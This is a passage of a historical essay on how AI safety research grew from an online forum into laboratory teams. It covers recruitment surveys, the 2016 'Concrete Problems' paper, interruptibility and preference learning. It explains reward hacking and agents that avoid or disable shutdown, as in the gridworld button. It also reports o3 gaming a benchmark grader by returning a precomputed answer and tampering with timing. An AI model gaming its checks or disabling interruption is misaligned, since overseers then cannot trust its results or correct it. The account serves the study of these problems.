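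Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with about 350 people. In the results Lightcone Infrastructure published, about 125 respondents named the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours among their four most important influences, 90 named university groups, 45 named Yudkowsky's writing and 40 named the rest of LessWrong. LessWrong also became a less common starting point for effective altruists in general. It was the first source for 12% of them in 2018 and 9.6% in 2019, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, and *EA Survey 2022* also found that it had become less common.

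### Entry through training programmes

Newcomers can now enter the field without passing through a forum. MATS is a fellowship that pairs about 120 people at a time with experienced safety researchers for twelve weeks. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, compared with 227 applicants for MIRI's workshops in the second half of 2013. MATS based half of an applicant's score for the experimental research track on research skills and 35% on technical execution, in which machine learning engineering counted most.

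Most participants seem to stay in the field. MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. It had earlier surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and of the 72 who replied (46%), 78% were in alignment research. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply, so the true share may be lower. The unsigned analysis also covers a 2025 alumni survey, but its percentages are hard to trust because its commentary puts 50% to 80% of respondents in safety organisations, while its table puts at least 83% of every group there.

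The number of applicants shows that many people will apply for safety research when someone offers a clear way in, but it is poor evidence that they would have done so in 2010. In 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, when AI was constantly in the news and safety teams were hiring. In 2013, MIRI could offer a week of mathematics and, for one or two people, a job.

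### The readers who left no trace

All of this evidence comes from people who joined. Open Philanthropy acknowledges this problem. Rose calls the survey mainly a record of success stories and notes that it would not have included anyone the community had wholly repelled. To see how serious this is, suppose two forums each have 1,000 technically trained readers.

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
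| Readers who join the field | 10 | 10 |
| Readers whom the forum puts off | 300 | 0 |
| Readers who lose interest for other reasons | 690 | 990 |
| Names in a table of careers | 10 | 10 |

Anyone who traces the joiners' careers will find the same ten people in both cases. How much harm Forum A did depends on how many of the 300 readers would have joined a field whose members had better manners. The forum lost three recruits if one in a hundred would have joined, and thirty if one in ten would have, which is three times as many as it gained.

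Asking recruits what they disliked does not by itself show how many people stayed away because of it. In a hypothetical third forum, 200 of the 1,000 readers dislike the tone but ignore it, and 2.5% of all readers join. That makes 25 recruits, five of whom dislike the tone. In a fourth forum, 500 of the 1,000 readers dislike the tone, and because of it only 1% of them join, compared with 4% of the others. The result is again 25 recruits, five of whom dislike the tone. A survey of recruits would find the same share of complaints in both forums, although the tone drove nobody away from the third and 15 people away from the fourth. The negative answers in Open Philanthropy's survey are compatible with either case.

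To tell such cases apart, a researcher would have to start from a list compiled without regard to who joined, such as everyone who began a doctorate in machine learning at ten large departments between 2008 and 2013. The researcher would ask each person whether and where they had encountered the arguments, what they thought of them at the time, and whether they had ever considered working on the problem. MIRI's files contain a smaller list of this kind, the 37 workshop applicants it judged promising in 2013 who attended no workshop that year. Their careers would show what became of able people who came close to joining but went no further at that point.

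Even with a good list, people would be recalling their opinions more than a decade later, after ChatGPT had changed what many of them think. Readers of LessWrong also chose to read it, so they differed from students who heard the same case from a professor. A fair comparison would need people who encountered one version of the case or the other by chance, for example because a visiting speaker came in their first year.

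### Recruits who went to build AI

Some technical people the arguments reached decided to build advanced AI, and Shane Legg is the clearest early case. According to the encyclopedia article *Shane Legg*, he wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked about his work, and Legg listed the safety of advanced AI among his interests, along with neural networks and financial markets.

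In an online comment shortly before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Legg said he would prefer an organisation that backed several promising AGI teams and dropped those that failed to make progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background until one team was making good progress, and then the focus would move to making that team's design as safe as possible. This was consistent with his answer to Kruel that safety was hard to analyse without a concrete understanding of AGI, which implied that someone had to make progress on AGI first.

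Legg also used the subject to choose colleagues. He told TIME that he would bring up AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Many applicants at the time thought it absurd even when it came from a fellow researcher who was offering them work.

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, has credited the early community with even more influence. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. OpenAI started that December. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision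 to start OpenAI.

Altman may have been teasing a prominent opponent of his company. His claim about DeepMind's funding is easier to support than his others. Legg and Hassabis approached Peter Thiel around the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first investors. But Legg had already been working on machine intelligence for years, so he probably got money and contacts from the community rather than his ambition.

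Lightcone Infrastructure claims that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. It made this claim in a fundraising appeal for LessWrong, so it would want to believe it. It had less to gain from adding, in the same appeal, that its wider social circle had probably done about as much harm as good, and that it didn't know which was larger.

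These cases complicate any count of lost recruits. If a friendlier approach had won over another twenty machine learning researchers in 2010, some of them might have drawn Legg's conclusion and tried to build AGI. Some people are also hard to classify. MATS lists three alumni who said they were working on AI capabilities, and one of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that he wasn't trying to slow AI down, and that his safety research, if anything, might speed it up a little.

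## How the problem was restated for machine learning researchers, 2015 to 2016

In June 2016, Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei published their first well-known safety work for machine learning researchers, a paper they co-wrote. In the eighteen months before that, other people had restated the case for concern in terms that most of the field was willing to endorse.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

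The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI, including Russell, Legg and Hassabis. None came from MIRI or FHI. Yudkowsky sat on a panel about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction, and Bostrom spoke in the same session. The other sessions covered jobs, the law, and how and when people might build human-level AI.

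Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's main donors, helped to pay for the conference, so the early community was still involved. The organisers admitted no journalists and allowed nobody to pass on a speaker's remarks without permission. Researchers could therefore take the danger seriously there without being reported in the press. Because of the same restrictions, historians know much more about who attended than about what they concluded.

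The open letter that accompanied the conference reached many people who had not attended. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists LeCun, Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, though the caption of the conference's group photograph names none of them. Etzioni, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed. The signatories agreed that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and that research to ensure this was timely. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". A person concerned only with self-driving cars could have signed it, so the 8,000 or more signatures are weak evidence that researchers had accepted the early community's case. In *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong user who linked to the conference slides nevertheless welcomed another year of AI risk "going mainstream".

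Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the research that the letter recommended. They divided the technical research into four areas. Verification means checking that engineers built the system right, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Security concerns attackers, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong. The paper covers these areas first for the near future and then for the long term.

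"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" used seL4 as its near-term example of verification. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its developers had checked it mathematically against an exact description of what it should do. For the long term, the paper discussed systems that modify themselves and described the difficulty MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. On LessWrong this had looked like a strange problem about imaginary agents, but alongside seL4 it looked like an extension of work that computer scientists already respected.

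Russell and colleagues also asked readers to concede very little about AGI. They pointed out that Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. If the chance of building very capable AI was more than negligible, they argued, some research on its dangers was worth funding, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Most of Kruel's sceptical respondents had thought AGI was far off, and they could accept this argument without changing their minds. But Russell and colleagues reported that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", which suggests that some researchers objected to the subject however politely it was raised.

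The letter led to grants. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would share about $7 million over three years. Elon Musk gave most of the money and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the programme was the first of its kind.

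Almost 300 proposals is a large number for a subject that had employed so few people, but it is hard to interpret. Some proposals dealt with law or economics, and some winners were already committed to the subject. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) reports that £1 million went to FHI and its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Applicants also encountered the new wording, the famous signatures and the money at about the same time, so nobody can say which led them to apply.

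### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Steinhardt, meanwhile, was writing for his own colleagues. In a 2015 online essay he discussed the long-term and short-term safety of AI together, much as he had urged MIRI to do in January 2014. Christiano had started a blog on controlling AI, and one of the new grants supported him. Steinhardt's and Christiano's informal writing helped inspire a paper they wrote with Amodei and three others.

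*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) presented five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended harm caused by the poor design of a machine learning system. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective (the quantity the system learns to maximise), or may have a correct way to judge the system's behaviour that takes too many resources to use often. Even with the right objective, a system can do damage while it is still learning or after learning from unsuitable data. The paper illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

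| Problem | What the robot might do | An experiment the authors suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | Have an agent move a block past many vases, in a new layout each time, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Let an agent distort its own perceptions in a simulation, and see whether it still pursues the real goal |
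| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object | Reveal the reward in only 10% of practice runs, first in simple balancing tasks and then in Atari games |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | Build a set of simulated worlds whose dangers a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use factory chemicals in an office | Train a speech recogniser that can tell when noise or an unfamiliar accent makes it unreliable |

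A doctoral student with one computer could have started on the vase experiment that week and produced a score for other people to beat. The last experiment came from the trouble Amodei had had with accents at Baidu.

The discussion of side effects shows how much technical work lay behind the parable. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward for every change in its surroundings:

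reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, starting state)

Here d measures how different two states of the world are, and λ sets how much the difference matters. A robot with this objective will avoid breaking the vase, but it will also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. That fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, since suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. The designer could also penalise the robot for having influence over its surroundings, but then it might smash the vase so that it no longer has the power to smash it later. Amodei and colleagues did not solve the problem, but their explanation of why the obvious solutions fail showed newcomers where to begin.

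The early community had already thought about this. The paper credits an informal discussion of "low impact agents" to FHI's Stuart Armstrong, who had written a 2012 post called "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed". His post and the 2016 section concern the same problem, but only the 2016 section came with an experiment and a list of related machine learning papers.

Several other problems survived the change of audience, though some did not.

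| The early community's version | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An AI fills the universe with smiling faces | A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt dumps it out and collects it again | A robot closes its eyes |
| An AI resists being switched off | A long-term problem of control | A brief mention under side effects |
| Low-impact AI | Goals of limited scope | One of the five problems |
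| The Löbian obstacle | A long-term problem of verification | Not among the problems |
| Decision theory for agents that can predict one another | A long-term problem of validity | Not among the problems |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) changed the selection of MIRI's problems as well as the wording. It kept those that a learning system could display in a simulation and left out most of agent foundations. This supports the critics who blamed the choice of problems for the lack of recruits. It gives less support to the view that clearer essays on the same problems would have been enough.

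"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" publicly kept its distance from the early community. It said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. It listed MIRI and FHI under "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own. But its acknowledgements thanked Karnofsky, Daniel Dewey of FHI and Marcello Herreshoff, the co-author of MIRI's paper on the Löbian obstacle, for discussions and comments.

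### From smiling faces to reward hacking

According to MIRI's summary of the October 2013 meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei found failures like Yudkowsky's smiling faces implausible. Less than three years later, both co-authored a paper with a long section on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend.

The two ideas have the same mathematical form. Let V be the value of a system's behaviour to its designer and R the reward that the system receives. The designer can't write V down exactly, so he writes an R that usually agrees with it. Call the difference G, for the reward that the system gains by gaming:

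R = V + G

The system picks the behaviour with the highest R. As long as G is zero for everything it knows how to do, that behaviour also has the highest V. Now suppose, using invented numbers, that an office contains 20 messes and the robot earns one point for each mess its camera no longer shows.

| Behaviour | V: messes cleaned up | G: messes merely out of sight | R: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
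| Clean slowly | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clean well | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clean a little and push the rest under a rug | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If a robot has discovered only the first two behaviours, it will clean well, and a designer who tests it will conclude that the reward works. A better learner that discovers all four will cover the camera, because it gains 20 points by gaming the reward and loses only 10 by not cleaning, so improving the robot leaves the office dirtier. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

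To get Yudkowsky's example, let R be the number of smiling faces and V be human happiness. Telling jokes raises both. Manufacturing tiny pictures of smiling faces raises R almost without limit but leaves V unchanged, or lowers it disastrously if the machine needs the space and materials that people depend on. The arithmetic is the same as before, but this second machine would have to be able to remake the world, and nobody in 2016 could simulate one.

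### Wording, belief or a weaker claim

Part of the change was in the wording. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) published a conversation about the paper between Amodei and Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Amodei said that if an AI more powerful than people had the problems in his paper, the result would be something like Bostrom's scenarios. He had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking to read. He described his difference with them as "more tactical", because he wanted problems where he could test a guess, learn which part was wrong, and try again.

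His and Steinhardt's beliefs had probably moved too. In 2013 they had disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether "person" is a natural category even in the case of Terri Schiavo, an American patient whose doctors judged her to be in a permanent vegetative state. Yudkowsky thought it was not, which would make such concepts harder for a machine to learn correctly from examples. In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors raised a similar worry, warning that a reward based on a learned concept might be open to "adversarial counterexamples". These are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that a neural network confidently gets wrong. If a network had learned to recognise happiness, a system that maximised the network's output might find something that the network scored very highly but no person would call happy.

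Researchers first described such errors in deep networks in December 2013, two months after the meeting at MIRI. The paper does not show whether this evidence changed the two men's minds, because it has six authors and gives no account of how any of them came to their views. Steinhardt, who had considered long-term safety very important since at least January 2014, later made the connection with extreme risks more openly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, he writes that AI may automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades. Steinhardt (2023), in *Aligning Massive Models*, set out to connect failures in current systems with those people fear in future ones.

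The largest change was that the later researchers claimed less. Yudkowsky held that a very capable AI with a slightly wrong goal would destroy nearly everything people value. Amodei and his co-authors held that reward hacking was probably a general problem, that it would become more common as systems grew more complex, and that the risk of large accidents was hard to gauge. They added that in the simple systems of the day, such faults might not occur, or engineers could often correct them without much harm. Someone can accept all of this and still find the smiling faces example absurd. Steinhardt and Amodei could even have kept their 2013 opinion if they thought that a robot might cover its camera but that a machine able to remake the world would know the difference between a smile and happiness.

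"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does touch on the stronger claim. It says that a system which has found an easy way to get reward "won't be inclined to stop", and that if a person supplies the reward, the system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. But the paper's case for the research does not rest on these remarks, and a reader who cared only about better speech recognition could skip them.

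Machine learning researchers may have liked the paper for its style or because it required them to believe less, and the same uncertainty applies to the texts that Gates and Burns compared. The early community could have written more clearly and suggested experiments, but it could not have asked readers to believe less without leaving out what its members thought most important.

### How people received the paper in 2016

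That summer the White House co-hosted four public meetings on AI. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all of them and noticed researchers insisting that talks should stick to short-term issues. But when the same people described their own research, they kept raising control, transparency and bias, which she thought also mattered in the long term. Researchers seem to have objected more to talk of superintelligence than to the related technical questions.

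The new paper suited this audience. Amodei told Baum that the reaction had been more positive than he expected. Newspapers and websites presented the paper as practical engineering from Google instead of a warning about killer robots. Etzioni, who was publicly sceptical of long-term fears, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought people like Etzioni had been doubtful largely because it was unclear how anyone could work on the problem.

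OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), supports that explanation. In it, Christiano and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible at the time. They also reported that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing learning programs. In the same week, Steinhardt and others held a workshop on reliable machine learning at ICML.

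Amodei had a reason to describe the reception warmly, since he was promoting the paper and had just joined OpenAI. He also had little evidence of recruitment. He said only that "a number of people" had told him they wanted to work on these topics, some of them new to machine learning and some not. Baum wondered whether the real obstacle was indifference. He recalled engineers who used to listen to him talk about the social effects of their research and then tell him to get back to work. Amodei had met that attitude too, but he did not mind if much of the field shared it, as long as enough other people took an interest.

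"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also came close to testing Amodei's 2013 claim that a plain English description of a problem was enough. The paper solved none of its five problems, but it described each in ordinary words, explained why easy answers fail and suggested a first experiment. Able people did take the problems up, including new safety teams at the leading laboratories. However, the paper came from Google Brain, and it appeared after deep learning had produced agents that could misbehave in a video game. MIRI could have written plain English descriptions in 2013, but it lacked Google Brain's standing, and such agents were only just appearing.

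That summer MIRI produced its own agenda for machine learning, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch listed eight problems. Some closely resemble the five that Amodei and his co-authors listed. "Impact measures" are ways to limit side effects, and "informed oversight" meant helping a supervisor judge a system's work. Another problem was how to build a system that pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes. Amodei and his co-authors began with failures that people could reproduce on current systems, while MIRI began with a far more capable system and asked what would have to be true for it to be safe. By adopting the field's vocabulary, MIRI conceded that AGI might come from machine learning, but a student looking for an experiment to run would still have found the paper by Amodei and his co-authors easier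 to use.

### Criticism from people who study real accidents

The five problems could seem too modest to the early community, while other critics thought them too abstract. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of them with failures in actual products.

Their real-world example of the safe exploration problem was companies testing self-driving cars on public roads. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. A machine learning researcher might describe this as a system that failed when its supervisor was absent. But Uber's managers already had a way to check on operators and rarely used it, and American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car, which is the kind of control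 that researchers on interruptible AI try to guarantee, but he had come to rely on the automation and did not act.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect was the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations. Netflix released customers' viewing records for the contest, and a class action over privacy followed. Raji and Dobbe used the case to question the assumption that designers mean well and fail to foresee the harm, since a company may knowingly accept harm to other people.

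For scalable oversight they chose a cancer advice system that IBM built with a hospital in Houston. The hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. The developers could not get patients' records, so they trained the system on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their advice about lung cancer, but the system did not. This is a proxy failing to track the real goal, as the 2016 paper describes, but the cause was a privacy law and the decision to go ahead without the records.

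Four products are too few to show how often the fault lies with organisations rather than objectives, and Raji and Dobbe left out reward hacking and distributional shift, where the fault is more plainly in the software. Their examples do show that "concrete" was a relative term. Amodei and his co-authors had moved the subject from imagined superintelligence to simulated robots, which brought it close to the work of machine learning researchers but left it some distance from that of people who investigate crashes or study how companies behave.

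### What became of the five problems

Later researchers revised the list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), whose authors again included Steinhardt and Schulman, proposed four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, the last of which covers hazards in how people deploy a system. Dan Hendrycks explained the purpose to the Alignment Newsletter, saying he would try to win the field over "with interesting problems" instead of the philosophy of alignment, and help make safety work a source of prestige. He also warned that the community would not grow if its members sneered at people working on nearer concerns. In 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* still set the two lists side by side and described the newer one as the broader.

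By 2025 reward hacking had moved from toy examples to the most advanced commercial systems. In June of that year METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on a task to write a faster program. It found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed, returned that as its own, and interfered with the timing. The term "scalable oversight" is also still in use, but now mainly for the harder problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot reliably judge, however much time they spend.

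## The safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine learning researchers experiments to try, but anyone who wanted to spend years on them still needed an employer. Around 2016, safety groups at DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco began hiring, as did the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell set up at the University of California, Berkeley.

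### Who founded, paid for and joined them

DeepMind could have started safety research much earlier. Shane Legg was already interested in safety when he co-founded the company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016). But DeepMind's first widely reported safety paper appeared only in June 2016. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, who worked at FHI and was a MIRI research associate. Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* quotes Orseau calling the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research".

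Business Insider later reported that DeepMind had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for a safety group, but could not establish when the group had formed. The best early staff list is the author list of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., November 2017), which has eight names, all at DeepMind. Legg and Krakovna had dealt with the risk community before they worked on safety at DeepMind, and Leike was a research associate at FHI. Orseau had written a paper with Armstrong. Tom Everitt was also at the Australian National University, where Marcus Hutter's group had published a paper based on a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI supported. The other three, Ortega, Miljan Martic and Andrew Lefrancq, have no known earlier tie to the risk community.

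OpenAI's team came from a much smaller circle. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and most of its work was ordinary AI research. Its two best-known early safety researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had both known MIRI's arguments for years. When OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, the foundation recommended $30 million over three years in general support, rather than only a research grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017), and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky, who had argued for a large field of academic researchers when he and Amodei met Yudkowsky in 2013, was by 2017 helping to build one inside a company-like laboratory.

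The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch grant on 29 August 2016, after Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of that was already committed, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money. The seven named co-investigators and collaborators were six computer science professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan and one psychology professor. None came from the staff of MIRI or FHI.

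| Group | Began | Main early funder | Early staff on record | Earlier ties to the risk community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety team | Around 2016 | Google | Eight authors, November 2017 | Three clear, two slight, three none known |
| OpenAI safety team | 2016 | OpenAI's donors, then Open Philanthropy | Amodei and Christiano | Both |
| CHAI | August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Russell and seven other professors | Russell, who had spoken at Oxford in 2013 |

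The two company teams mostly hired people who already took AI risk seriously, while CHAI brought in established academics from outside the community. The real contrast is probably a little weaker, because these lists omit engineers who joined a laboratory without writing papers, and someone with no recorded tie to the community may still have read LessWrong.

### What a job offered that a forum could not

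In 2013 a computer scientist who found the arguments about AI risk convincing could read about them, post about them, or apply for one of the two positions MIRI expected to fill. By 2017 he could earn a salary working on the problem at two of the world's leading AI laboratories. Other people already worked on it for a living, so a newcomer did not have to explain why he thought it mattered.

Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI partly because it thought a leading laboratory would lend legitimacy to safety research and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. It also funded CHAI at Berkeley, hoping to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and consider a career in it. A doctoral student there could have a supervisor who understood the problem, examiners in a respected department, and papers that counted towards the next job. Even so, Open Philanthropy thought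 there was only a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

Computing power was less of an obstacle than one might expect. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind taught programs to play Atari games from human judgements, and estimated that one training run cost about $25 in rented computing. The five hours of human labour it needed would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. A student could have paid for a single run, but would have lacked colleagues who knew how to make such a fragile method work and the money to repeat it every time it failed.

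### A robot that does not mind being stopped

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 DeepMind paper by Orseau and Armstrong, took up the early community's worry about machines that resist being switched off. It described a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch more valuable boxes from outside. It often rains, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot learns that going out tends to earn less than expected, so it starts to stay inside, although nobody wanted that.

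Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, outside the task it is learning. They called a learner safely interruptible if, however often people stop it, it still comes to behave as though nobody would ever stop it again. Whether a learner has this property depends on one term in its update rule. Two of the standard algorithms in reinforcement learning are Q-learning and Sarsa:

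Q-learning: new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action)

Sarsa: new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives later rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers and γ at 1, that a person stops a robot half the time it goes through a doorway. Continuing is worth 10 points and being stopped is worth nothing. Sarsa averages over what actually happened, so it values the doorway at about 5. Q-learning values it at 10, because it uses the best available action even if somebody prevented it. If another route avoids the doorway and is worth 6, the Sarsa robot will take it and so avoid interruption, while the Q-learning robot will still use the doorway.

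The robot also has to try every action often enough to learn about it, so Orseau and Armstrong let an interruption take effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1 over time. They proved that under these conditions Q-learning is already safely interruptible and Sarsa becomes so with a small change. They extended the result to an ideal learner that no computer could run. They offered this as a counterexample to the fear, which they traced to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

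Any student of reinforcement learning could check the proof, and the paper appeared at the established Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Yet the question came from the early community, as did the previous attempts to answer it, by Armstrong and MIRI's researchers. A MIRI newsletter that the Future of Life Institute (2016) republished called the newspaper coverage "often hyperbolic".

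The theorem also assumed that the robot could not tamper with the mechanism. Leike and colleagues removed that assumption in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight problems on boards no larger than ten squares by ten. In one, a program has to cross a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the program, which then loses a point per step until the game ends. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruption. The program scores more points by detouring to press the button, but Leike and colleagues evaluated it on a second score, hidden from the program, that gives no credit for doing so.

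Leike and colleagues tested two recent deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the gridworlds. With some tuning, both became good at earning the visible reward, but both did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the visible one. The project was openly modelled on data sets such as ImageNet, but Leike and colleagues chose the problems with very powerful agents in mind, including AGI. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), by people in the research programme SPAR, still used the same gridworlds, with language models as the agents.

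### Nine hundred choices for a backflip

The first well-known result from OpenAI's team was a joint project with DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train a program on a task that nobody could write down as a formula. The program tries things out and sends a person two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and the person picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict those choices by estimating a reward for each clip. The program practises whatever earns the most estimated reward, then sends the person new clips to compare.

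If R1 and R2 are the network's estimates of the total reward in two clips, it predicts the person's choice as follows:

probability of choosing clip 1 = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If R1 is 3 and R2 is 2, the network predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first clip. If people keep choosing the second clip, training raises R2 and lowers R1. Chess ratings use the same idea to turn wins and losses into a score for each player.

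With 700 comparisons, the program did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, it had mixed results with 5,500 comparisons. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded it for any progress towards overtaking. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They did not see how anyone would write a reward for a backflip by hand.

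They encountered reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training fixed this.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was ordinary machine learning in its benchmarks, its methods and its venue, the NIPS conference. It cited researchers with no apparent link to MIRI who had been training programs from human ratings and preferences since at least 2011. The paper made the method work with deep learning and on far more complex tasks. Four of its six authors (Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei) had earlier dealings with the risk community, so people the community had reached were now producing the kind of work its critics wanted. Overlapping groups of authors later used the method to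 train language models to summarise text and follow instructions, and it became a standard step in making chatbots.

### Paperclips or staples

CHAI's best-known early idea predates the centre by two months. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) started from inverse reinforcement learning, the method for inferring goals from behaviour that Steinhardt had described to Yudkowsky in 2013. The older method assumes that the person does the task as well as possible while the machine observes. The paper turned this into a two-player game between a human who knows what she wants and a robot that does not. Both receive the human's reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning.

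In their example of the game, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips to staples, and the robot starts with no idea of her preference. If she maximizes the value of her own turn, she makes two paperclips. A robot that treats this as expert behaviour concludes only that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 more paperclips, for a joint output worth 47.84. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own turn, but the robot learns that she likes the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which raises the total to 51.

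Doing a task as well as you would alone is therefore not always the best way to show a machine what you want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information, a standard though difficult problem in AI. A reader could follow this without an opinion about superintelligence. The paper, which appeared at NIPS, cited Bostrom on the problem's long-term importance and gave self-driving cars and personal assistants as current applications.

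### Departures, successors and the letter of 2026

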